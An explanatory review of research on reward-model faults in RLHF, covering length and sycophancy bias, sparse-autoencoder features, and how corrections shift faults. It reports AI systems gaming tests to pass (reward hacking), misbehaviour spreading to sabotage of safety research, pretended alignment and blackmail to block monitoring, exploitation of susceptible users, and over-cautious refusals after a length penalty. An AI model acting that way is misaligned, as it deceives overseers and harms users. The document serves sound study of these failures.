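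Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reconstruct a reward model from the policy trained on it, without access to the original reward model. They train a new reward network to pick the policy's response out of a set whose other responses come from the model before RLHF. This works because RLHF changes a response's probability according to its reward, so the change reveals the reward up to a constant for each prompt. In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the originals.

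Beigi and colleagues then fit an autoencoder to the last hidden state of the new network. Its training loss also penalises the squared error in the score, (w·e)², but they don't report how much error remains. They count a feature as a hacking feature if it raises the reward on known hacked responses and its average contribution on those responses is more than two standard deviations above its usual average. Identifying these features requires roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so the method can't find a fault that nobody suspects.

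For a policy that had learned to pad its responses, it flagged 22 features, and GPT-4o's descriptions of them fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. The features' total contribution identified hacked responses with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for a simple rule designed to detect padding. In a synthetic test, training with a reward that penalised the hacking features reduced the gap between the flawed reward and the true one from 1.86 to 0.41.

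The method separates hacked from ordinary responses more convincingly than it separates one fault from another. It puts all the flagged features into a single "hacking" part of the reward, and it can flag any feature that is common in the labelled examples. If those examples contain many needless caveats, a penalty on the caveat features may also discourage justified caveats.

### An exact sum need not be the only one

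Removing the error term does not make the features meaningful. An ordinary reward model's score is already an exact weighted sum of the numbers in its hidden state. The score was also an exact sum of feature contributions in a SARM ablation that replaced the trained encoder with a random one, and the model still reached 68.4 on RewardBench 2.

Two dictionaries can also give different exact sums for the same responses, much as turned axes could describe the same factors in the earlier examples. Let the last layer's weights again be 0.5 and 1. The separate dictionary has the length direction (1, 0) and the flattery direction (0, 1). The merged dictionary has the length direction and a combined direction (0.8, 0.6) for long, flattering answers:

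| Answer | Hidden state | Score from separate dictionary | Score from merged dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, candid | (4, 0) | 2 for length | 2 for length |
| Long, flattering | (4, 3) | 2 for length + 3 for flattery | 5 for the combination |
| Short, flattering | (0, 3) | 3 for flattery | No exact sum |

If the data contain no short, flattering answers, both dictionaries are exact. The merged one needs only one active feature per answer, so training for sparsity will select it. If a developer deletes the flattery feature from the separate dictionary, the reward for the long, flattering answer falls from 5 to 2, the same as for the long, candid one. Deleting the combined feature lowers it to 0 because this also removes the 2 points for length.

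Short, flattering answers would rule out the merged dictionary, because it could reproduce them only by giving length a negative strength, which the autoencoder does not allow. Sparsity therefore helps to separate two faults only if each sometimes occurs without the other. The same condition applies to a regression on named faults.

Mathematicians have worked out when a sparse sum is unique for a fixed dictionary. Let μ be the dictionary's *coherence*, the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two of its directions. If a hidden state is an exact sum of k directions, and

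k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

then no other sum from the same dictionary uses as few directions. With a coherence of 0.1, this covers up to five active features.

A dictionary with far more directions than dimensions can't have very low coherence. SAFER's smaller model has a hidden state of 2,048 numbers and a dictionary of 16,384 directions. The coherence of these directions is at least 0.02 however they are arranged, so the guarantee covers at most 24 active features, but SAFER uses 64. The sum may still be unique for most hidden states, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

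The condition also assumes the dictionary is known, but an autoencoder has to learn it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says that little is known about whether trained dictionaries satisfy such conditions. The paper adds that the usual encoder, which is almost linear, may be too simple to find the sparsest sum even when that sum is unique.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, high coherence is probably unavoidable in large language models. As a remedy, it describes fine-tuning the model and its autoencoder together while keeping the directions close to perpendicular. Doing this to a reward model would give a more identifiable dictionary, but the dictionary would describe the altered model rather than the original.

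### Whether two training runs agree

If the data determined a single dictionary and training reliably found it, two autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values would learn the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this on language models. It matched the features of two autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the directions that detect the two features and between the directions that reconstruct them. Only 30% of features were shared between autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for autoencoders with about 33,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

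Across nine autoencoder runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given run appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared features had clear and accurate descriptions, so a clear description is little evidence that another run would find the same feature. TopK autoencoders depended more on their starting values than an older design did. SARM, SAFER and IR³ all use TopK, so a second run of any of them might well produce a different list of features.

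Separate runs share more features when their dictionaries are smaller. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), two runs shared 91.8% of features with dictionaries of 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, though the largest dictionaries also allowed twice as many active features. A small dictionary leaves less room for arbitrary choices, but it may also have to combine faults that a larger one could list separately.

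Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the language model GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, because it uses only the reconstruction directions and lets several features share a match. There is no single standard for measuring agreement. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, reports three different measures.

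The average combines two distinct groups of features. Most were stable, recurring in nearly every run, while a smaller, unstable group recurred in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from each group and measured how much worse the autoencoder reproduced the hidden state and GPT-2 predicted the next word. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often. Even so, removing the stable features did far more damage. The unstable ones mostly responded to surface details, such as punctuation or fragments of words.

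The unstable features differed between runs, but as a group they covered similar directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern in synthetic data with known features. The autoencoders recovered the space that the features covered but not the features themselves, which resembles block identifiability.

These findings suggest that, in a developer's list of contributions to a reward, a padding feature recurring across runs is a reasonable candidate for a real component. If several features change from run to run within the same space, their combined contribution is more reliable than how it is divided among them. But a recurring feature can still be a mixture. If every flattering answer in the data is long, for example, every run may learn the merged dictionary.

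### Features that track something else

A feature can also separate good responses from bad ones without measuring what makes a response good. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at reasoning problems from reinforcement learning. They ran these texts through Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model, and trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on its hidden states.

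They measured separation by the silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when each forms its own tight cluster. The score was 0.005 with all the features, and rose to 0.79 when they mapped the responses using only the features that individually distinguished the two groups. Taken alone, the higher score could be mistaken for evidence that they had found features for good reasoning.

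Nagilla and colleagues then checked simpler explanations. A classifier using only words and short phrases told the groups apart with an AUC of 0.83, or 0.75 on held-out texts. A response's length, whether it finished its reasoning section, and whether it boxed its final answer together gave an AUC of 0.70. Of the high-reward responses, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. They conclude that the features mostly tracked whether the solution was complete.

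The three facts may not fully explain the separation. Their AUC of 0.70 has a wide margin of error (±0.20), and the word classifier still reached 0.83 after the researchers removed the phrases that mark an answer. Either way, wording and form were enough to tell most of the responses apart, so the separation is not evidence that the model represents the quality of reasoning.

Part of the 0.79 also came from selecting the features and scoring them on the same 2,000 responses. An autoencoder that other researchers had trained on ordinary text barely separated the groups: none of its features passed the same selection threshold, and the 50 that differed most between groups gave a silhouette score of only 0.02. Nagilla and colleagues did not train an autoencoder on similar reasoning texts that hadn't been filtered by reward, so their results don't show whether the filtering made the difference.

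The same problem can arise whenever researchers choose features by comparing chosen with rejected responses, or hacked with ordinary ones. If the hacked responses are also longer, a feature for length will separate them from the ordinary ones and could be mistaken for a feature for hacking. Before naming a feature chosen this way, a developer should check whether length, format or a simple word classifier separates the same groups equally well.

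### What an intervention adds

Nagilla and colleagues did not alter any features, so their results show which features accompany a high reward, but not which ones the reward model uses. In an intervention, a researcher changes one feature while keeping the text the same, runs the rest of the network and records the new score. Suppose a flattery feature is active in most high-scoring answers, but setting it to zero leaves their scores unchanged. Then either the scores did not depend on that feature in those answers, or another part of the network made up for its loss.

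Setting feature i to zero at the last layer lowers the score by zi(w·di), so a developer can calculate the effect without running an experiment. At an earlier layer, the developer has to measure the effect because later parts of the network may amplify the change, offset it or be unaffected by it. Nadaf's tests of ArmoRM and the Skywork model also suggest that measurement is necessary.

Changing a feature inside the reward model can show that the score depends on it, but not what the feature represents. If a feature labelled "flattery" is also active in long candid answers, deleting it will lower the scores of flattering answers, as expected, but also those of long candid answers. To check the label, a developer has to edit the text instead, once by adding flattery without changing the length and once by adding length without flattery. If the label is right, only the first edit should strengthen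 the feature.

The two kinds of change can also be combined. Suppose adding flattery without changing the response's length raises the score by 1.5 points and strengthens the flattery feature in the last hidden state by 2. If the last layer gives that feature a weight of 0.5, the feature accounts for 2 × 0.5 = 1 of the 1.5 points. The other half point comes from other features or the error term, so deleting the flattery feature would leave a third of the reward for flattery in place.

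## If one component is removed, does the misbehaviour stop?

A developer who has estimated how much a reward model pays for one fault can subtract that amount and train on what is left. Lamparth and colleagues study the plainest version of this correction. The developer takes g, the weight that a regression on the audit distribution gives to a feature φ such as length, and replaces the reward r with

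r′ = r − gφ

Deleting a probe direction and ArmoRM's adjustment for verbosity follow the same pattern, though they estimate the amount to subtract in other ways.

### A test that the correction always passes

The obvious check, running the regression again on the corrected reward, can't show whether g was a good estimate. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the weight on φ will always be exactly zero and the other weights will be unchanged. If φ is itself on the list of features, regressing φ on that list gives φ a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. Subtracting gφ from the reward therefore subtracts g from the weight on φ and doesn't change the others. This happens with any reward model.

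The earlier regression left out length. The reward was 2q + s + 0.5L, and sycophantic answers were 100 words longer on average, so the analyst found a weight of 1.5 for sycophancy instead of 1. Subtracting 1.5s therefore overcorrects, leaving 2q − 0.5s + 0.5L. Repeating the same regression doesn't reveal the error, because the estimated weight for sycophancy is now −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. A sycophantic answer now scores half a point less than an equally correct candid one of the same length, and a policy can recover the half point by adding 100 words of padding.

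### How another fault can grow

Training acts on the responses that the policy itself writes (the *policy-induced distribution*), and these can differ a good deal from the audit responses. Lamparth and colleagues work out what happens when the features are normally distributed. If they have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ under the reference policy, and the reward gives them the weights c, the average features of the best policy are

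Σc / β

Suppose β is 1 and the reward is the sum of three features, each with variance 1: length, stated confidence and quality. Under the reference policy, the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5, because hedging adds words, and the correlation between length and quality is 0.25, because longer answers cover more. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

| Average under | Length | Confidence | Quality |
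|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy trained on the full reward | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Policy trained with length removed | −0.25 | 1 | 1 |

Removing the reward for length makes responses shorter, as intended, but also more confident and lower in quality. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution* and describe it as optimisation pressure moving from one feature to another. In this example, however, the weight on confidence is 1 both before and after the removal. Longer responses from the reference policy tend to be less confident and better, so the reward for length had kept confidence down and quality up until it was removed.

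They classify a correction by what happens to the true reward, meaning what people actually want, and to the other faults on the developer's list:

| True reward | No other listed fault changes | Another listed fault changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Any change in another fault counts as a side effect, even a decrease, so some of these side effects would be welcome. Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much, in which case subtracting less would help. It can also happen because the feature carried real information about quality, and then even a small subtraction can do harm.

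The result can also depend on which responses the developer used to estimate g. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' simulations, the reward included both length and its square. An audit set with responses of average length gave g = 1, and the correction lowered the true reward by 0.10. When the audit responses were 1.5 standard deviations shorter than average, g was −1.40. The same procedure then increased the reward for length, and the true reward rose by 0.14.

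### The length experiment in full

Lamparth and colleagues used the length experiment outlined earlier to test whether substitution occurs in a language model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model with GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the others. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each score and did four 600-step runs at each setting.

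They then tested the policies' knowledge with TriviaQA and MMLU. TriviaQA has open-ended quiz questions, and the policy had to state how likely its answer was to be right. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
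| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| AUC of confidence as a sign of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

At the larger penalty, the changes in length, stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy are statistically significant, but the change in MMLU accuracy is not. Lamparth and colleagues classify this result as harmful substitution. They argue that reward models tend to favour confident answers and that a length penalty discourages hedging in particular. Sycophancy showed no clear trend. When a user questioned a correct answer, the policies switched to a wrong one 58%, 65% and 60% of the time as the penalty rose.

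The harm is clear, but the evidence that it was substitution is weaker. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase. A policy that had become worse at quiz questions without changing its tone would have produced much the same result, and that would be overcorrection rather than substitution. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward for confidence played a larger part in the penalised runs, or whether those policies refused to answer more often.

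The size of the penalty also matters. Training without a penalty lengthened responses by only 12 tokens. A penalty of 4 more than reversed this increase, and a penalty of 8 left responses 22 tokens shorter than before training. The clear damage therefore came at 8, where the penalty did much more than cancel the reward model's bias towards longer responses. At 4, confidence and accuracy moved in the same directions as at 8, but the changes were at or near the edge of what four runs can detect. Even at 8, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

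Lamparth and colleagues also cite a 2025 re-test by Miao and colleagues, who applied a length penalty of the same form to three other language models. The remaining reward hacking in those models took the form of over-cautious refusals, nearly the opposite of overconfidence. Miao and colleagues gave examples but did not compare refusal rates with those of a policy trained without the penalty. Still, the examples suggest that a developer who penalises length may need to watch for more than overconfidence.

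### Two published corrections, tested again

A fixed penalty charges the same price for every word. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, instead estimate the price from the scores. They assume that

r(x) = r*(x) + b(length of x)

where r* is the reward without the bias and b changes only gradually with length. They fit a curve to score against length by *local regression*, which fits a separate line around each length and gives nearby responses the most weight. Subtracting the curve is the correction. It needs no new labels or training, and 300,000 scores take 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models it raised RewardBench scores by 3.11 points on average, compared with 2.18 for a fixed penalty. The effect on single models ranged from −1.02 to 9.22 points.

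The method also assumes that longer responses are no better than shorter ones on average, so it removes any reward for thoroughness that rises with length.

The curve also pools responses to all prompts, so the arbitrary constant for each prompt can distort it. Suppose 100 extra words add 0.5 to the score of an answer to any given prompt, but scores across the whole dataset rise by 1 per 100 words. Subtracting the overall trend leaves a reward of −0.5 per 100 words within each prompt, so the corrected reward favours short answers as strongly as the original favoured long ones.

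Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern when they re-tested the calibration, along with Fein and colleagues' length probe, on five reward models. For each prompt, a small Llama model wrote 64 responses and the reward model picked the best. On general instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of prompts for comparing chatbots, the calibration cut the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But the average size of the correlation within prompts rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The win rates below compare each corrected model's picks with the uncorrected model's, after an adjustment for length:

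| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, uncorrected | After calibration | After probe | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

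After calibration, all three Skywork models switched from favouring long answers to favouring short ones. On school maths problems, however, calibration left all five models favouring longer solutions, and the AllenAI model's picks were correct 67.9% of the time, down from 71.5%.

The calibration's win rates are all within two points of 50%, so it made little difference on these prompts. The correlation within prompts doesn't predict which models improve. The smallest Skywork model ended up with the strongest preference for short answers and still improved, whereas the probe brought the AllenAI model's correlation almost to zero and produced the worst result in the table. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure other faults in the chosen responses, so they can't tell whether the losses came from substitution or overcorrection.

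They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, the true reward, or a stand-in for it, fell in at least one setting. For two of the five (the calibration and the probe), the evidence is the re-test above. In another, Bu and colleagues trained a policy on data balanced by length. GPT-4o preferred its answers to the ordinary policy's 25% of the time and rated them worse 45% of the time. Twelve more works reported a better policy but did not report how a stated list of other faults changed. The remaining 13 either did not measure the correction's effect on the policy or did not isolate it. None of the 30 measured the policy's stated confidence. The survey therefore does not establish how common substitution is, because most of the works collected no data that could reveal it.

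### Four policies with one set of audit results

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no audit can determine the outcome of a correction for every policy. For any β, there are four reference policies for which every score computed on the audit distribution is the same, but the correction results in success with one policy, success with a side effect with another, substitution with a third and overcorrection with the fourth. This holds even if the score uses the original reward, the corrected reward, all the listed features and the true reward.

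The proof uses the normal model from above. The reward is again the sum of length, a second fault and quality, and the true reward is quality alone. In the audit data the three are independent, so the regression gives each a weight of 1 and the correction removes length. The reference policies differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. With β at 1, removing length changes the average of each by minus its correlation with length:

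| Correlation of length with second fault | Correlation of length with quality | Change in second fault | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the published proof, the correlation with the second fault is +0.5 instead of −0.5, so the second fault falls when the developer removes length. It is odd to call that substitution, but the theorem still holds, since reversing the sign makes the second fault rise and leaves the rest of the proof unchanged.

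A more serious limit is that only the reference policy varies. The theorem rules out a benchmark that certifies a corrected reward model for every policy, but a developer usually knows which policy they are about to train. They could tell the four cases in the table apart by measuring the correlations in that policy's responses, provided they can measure quality.

Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a general method for estimating, without any training, how correcting the reward would change each measured feature. If the audit set consists of the reference policy's responses and β is known, the developer can weight each response by exp(r/β), rescaled within each prompt, to estimate each feature's average under the policy trained on r. Weighting by exp(r′/β) instead gives the averages for the corrected reward, r′. The difference between the two averages is the estimated change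 in that feature.

Reweighting works only for mild optimisation. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of β, 10,000 weighted responses are about as informative as 3,700 unweighted ones. If the standard deviation is 3β, they are about as informative as one, because a few rare responses carry nearly all the weight. The responses that the trained policy comes to favour may not even be in the sample. A developer who knows the reference policy can therefore still solve the problem in principle, but has to extrapolate beyond the sample.

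In practice, audit scores partly predict how the trained policy will turn out. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with increasing amounts of label noise, then judged the resulting policies by the standards of the other reward models. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome when the reward model picked the best of several responses, and 0.61 when it trained a policy by reinforcement learning. These correlations are strong enough to help choose between a good and a bad reward model, but too weak to certify that one correction had no side effects.

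### A change of scale

Lamparth and colleagues make a separate argument that applies even when the reference policy is fixed. It relies on the earlier point that rescaling a reward acts like changing β but keeps every ranking the same, so most benchmark scores don't change.

Correcting a reward often changes its scale by accident. Suppose the reward gives length a weight of 0.5 and two other features a weight of 1 each. All three have variance 1, length has correlations of −0.6 and −0.4 with the other two, and those two are uncorrelated. Removing length raises the variance of the score from 1.25 to 2, because length had been offsetting some of the variation in the other features. The standard deviation grows by 26%, so training on the corrected reward has the same effect as restoring the original spread and lowering β by 21%. A developer who then sees more overconfidence may blame substitution,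 when the larger scale has pushed the policy further towards every feature that still raises the reward.

This blind spot is much easier to remove than the one in the theorem. The developer can compare the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction, or rescale the corrected reward to match. Some training code also rescales rewards at every step, which changes the effective β again, so it also helps to record the standard deviation during training.

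### What would be enough

Lamparth and colleagues' other theorem describes evidence that would be sufficient to classify a correction. It compares the best policy for the original reward with the best policy for the corrected one. If the developer knows how the true reward and every other spurious feature differ between the two policies, a simple rule assigns the correction to the right class. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those differences define the classes. The theorem is useful for identifying what to measure, but the measurements are hard to get.

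Developers have to use a stand-in for the true reward, and their conclusion can depend on which one they choose. In the length experiment, Lamparth and colleagues used TriviaQA. If they had used MMLU, the true reward would have appeared unchanged, and the same runs would have counted as neutral substitution.

The list of spurious features is no easier to get right. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the average true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed. They accept that preference data can't fully settle which features meet this condition, and that a clean result covers only the features on the list. If they had left confidence off their list, the length experiment would have looked like overcorrection, and a developer would have tried a smaller penalty without examining confidence.

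### Faults that rise together in the policy

Both theorems assume that training finds the best policy for each prompt separately. Under this assumption, the policy would answer a prompt with no reward attached exactly as the reference policy does. But a real policy is a single network, and training it on some prompts changes its answers to others. Two faults could therefore be separate terms in the reward and still increase together in the policy.

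In *Adversarial Reward Auditing* (2026), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, Beigi and colleagues optimised a policy to exploit only a reward model's bias towards verbosity, or only its bias towards sycophancy, and the other behaviour increased too. The mixing may have started in the reward, because the reward model represented the two exploits in almost the same way. But that cannot explain a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues, whom Lamparth and colleagues also cite. They fine-tuned five language models on conversations in a warmer style, without a reward model, and the models affirmed users' false beliefs about 40% more.

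The best-known case of misbehaviour spreading involves cheating on programming tasks. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on such tasks during reinforcement learning went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share their developers' aims. Lamparth and colleagues note that safety training could make such a model pass tests on prompts like those used in the training, but the misconduct persisted when the model worked as an agent.

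Jose and Stastny reproduced the spread in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that it could pass only by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so nearly every time by the end of training. Jose and Stastny also scored its misconduct on ten measures unrelated to programming, such as whether it would blackmail someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system. These scores rose as the model learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to.

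A single change to the training prompt prevented most of the spread from cheating to other misconduct. In this technique, called inoculation prompting, the prompt stated that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to cheat, but its misconduct scores were close to those of models that never had. The tests rewarded the same cheating with or without the change, so even perfect knowledge of the reward function would not have been enough to predict whether the other misconduct would appear.

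Telling the model the same thing in advance did not reduce its misconduct. Jose and Stastny trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had seen neither the documents nor the inoculation prompt.

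Other results on spread are mixed. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues, in a separate 2026 replication, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking, and the model showed no misalignment on their main test. However, an internal feature that they associate with a toxic persona became more active, which they regard as a possible early warning. The model learned from finished examples rather than its own attempts, which may explain part of the difference.

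Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that when as little as 1% of a model's training examples contained reward hacking, the model learned to do it, and later reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour and spread it to other kinds of task. Correcting the reward may therefore come too late if the model learned the misbehaviour before reinforcement learning began.

How much a fault grows also depends on the model and the setting. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models on the approval of simulated users, half of whom were susceptible, meaning they approved of advice that was bad for them. One trained model said "Go for it!" to a user who was thinking of smoking to stay thin, but gave a cautious new parent sensible advice about stress. When the models acted as life coaches, larger ones exploited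 susceptible users less (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84). When they gave advice as general assistants, larger ones exploited these users more (0.81). Many of the larger life-coaching models earned high approval with little harmful encouragement, so the reward for pleasing users could also be earned by pleasing them honestly.

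## How should a suspected mixture of faults be diagnosed?

Suppose an assistant's answers grew from 200 to 320 words during training, and it now goes along with users' mistakes 45% of the time, up from 30%. The reward may favour length, sycophancy, each separately, or only answers that are both long and sycophantic. These cases need different corrections, but we can't tell them apart from the assistant's behaviour. In the normal model from the last section, for example, a reward for length alone also raises sycophancy if the two are positively correlated under the reference policy.

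### Establishing what changed

The developer first needs answers from the reference policy and the trained policy to the same new prompts. The user should be wrong in some prompts and right in others, to show whether the assistant now agrees more with everyone or only with mistaken users. The comparison assumes that length doesn't sway the sycophancy graders. The developer can test this by padding some answers and having them graded again. If the sycophancy grades rise, length explains part of the apparent sycophancy. If the reference policy was already just as sycophantic, the fault predates this stage of training, and the developer should look for its source in earlier stages.

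A clear rise in both faults shows that the policy changed, but not that the reward favours either fault. The reward may also favour a fault that doesn't appear. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus for one chosen fault to the reward in each of eight training setups. In two of them, the policy never learned to earn the bonus.

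### Four versions of one answer

To test the reward itself, the developer collects several hundred prompts in which the user states a mistaken view, and writes four answers to each: short or long, candid or sycophantic. The reward model scores all four. If it pays one point for whatever it favours, the scores relative to the short, candid answer are:

| The reward pays for | Short, candid | Long, candid | Short, sycophantic | Long, sycophantic |
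|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sycophancy only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each separately | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the combination | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four answers should be equally wrong. In the running example, where r = 2q + s + 0.5L, a sycophantic wrong answer scores one point less than a candid correct answer of the same length, so the reward appears to punish sycophancy. The sycophantic answer scores one point more than a candid wrong answer of the same length. If a user with a cold plans to take antibiotics for five days, "Good thinking, five days should do it" should be compared with "No, you need ten", since antibiotics don't help a cold and both answers are wrong.

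Real scores will probably be less tidy than the table. Suppose the averages are 0, 0.6, 0.1 and 1.5, in the same order. The interaction is 1.5 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the reward rises with length in any answer but with sycophancy almost only in long ones.

This interpretation holds only if the edits changed nothing else that affects the score. A long sycophantic answer may use its extra words to argue that the user is right, while a long candid one uses them for background. The developer should therefore write another set of answers that adds the same neutral text to both kinds. If the interaction disappears, the reward model was rewarding one-sided argument, and a length penalty would be the wrong correction. If it remains, the developer can conclude that the model gives extra reward to the combination of length and sycophancy on these prompts. The test should include answers from the trained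 policy, since the effect may be different there.

### How many pairs

Suppose the developer compares sycophantic and candid answers of equal length and counts how often the sycophantic one scores higher. A reward model with no leaning either way would favour it in 50% of pairs. The formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the number of pairs needed to tell 55% from 50%:

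N = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 783

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55%. A small correction for counting in whole pairs raises the total to 803. Detecting a rate of 60% takes 194 pairs before that correction. Each pair should come from a different prompt, because scoring the same answers again adds no information and variants of one prompt are not independent tests.

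Even if the result is exactly 50% in 783 pairs, the 95% interval runs from 46.5% to 53.5%, so the developer can rule out a strong general leaning but not a weak one.

An interaction is harder to detect. The developer now splits the pairs equally between short and long answers and compares the two rates. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) that this difference has twice the standard error of the overall average. An interaction as large as the main effect therefore needs four times the sample, and one half as large needs 16 times. In each row below, the average rate is 55%, five points above indifference:

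| Rate for short answers | Rate for long answers | Difference | Total pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 10 points | about 780 |
| 52.5% | 57.5% | 5 points | about 3,130 |
| 53.75% | 56.25% | 2.5 points | about 12,520 |

A reward that favours sycophancy only in long answers is thus no harder to detect than the average effect. Detecting the interaction needs more data when the reward favours sycophancy everywhere and slightly more in long answers. With 783 pairs, the developer would have about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction in the last row. Gelman calculates that statistically significant estimates from such a study are, on average, more than three times too large.

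The developer needs fewer pairs if the analysis uses the size of each score gap as well as its sign. If the gaps are normally distributed, about 500 pairs are enough where signs alone would require 783. The sizes also help the developer avoid inferring an interaction between sycophancy and length where there is none. For example, sycophancy might add 0.5 on average to the scores of both short and long answers, while the gaps have a standard deviation of 1 among short answers and 2 among long ones. The sycophantic answer would then score higher in 69% of short pairs but only 60% of long pairs, even though the average gap is the same.

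### Finding where the payment came from

The reward model may have learned these preferences from its labellers or exaggerated a slight pattern in their choices. To find out which, the developer shows labellers the same edited pairs, repeating some to the same person to check whether an even split comes from labellers disagreeing with one another or from individuals choosing inconsistently. If labellers also favour the sycophantic answers, more labels of the same kind will reproduce the fault. If they don't, the developer should examine the training pairs and how the model generalised from them. This test assumes that the labellers resemble the people who made the original choices.

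Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, search the training pairs using influence functions, which estimate how the reward model's error on a small trusted set would change if one training pair counted slightly more. To detect length bias, they use a trusted set of pairs in which the better answer is concise. In a public dataset from Anthropic, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 labels ranked most harmful to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. The method is good at finding labels worth checking, but a wrong label isn't proof that the labeller was swayed by length, and 38 of the 100 flagged labels were correct.

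A reward can also favour length even if nobody prefers long answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of rubric rewards in which criteria met by including something carried 90.2% of the weight. Answers that met more of these criteria tended to be longer than other answers to the same prompt. Criteria met by leaving something out showed no such relation.

### Testing the explanation in training

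The last step is to train from the same reference policy under four rewards: the original, one without the length bonus, one without the sycophancy bonus, and one without either. The developer should match the spread of scores across the four rewards and repeat each run with several random seeds. With the averages above, removing the sycophancy bonus means subtracting 0.1 from the scores of short sycophantic answers and 0.9 from those of long ones. The subtraction requires a sycophancy detector that works on anything the policy writes, including answers unlike the edited ones.

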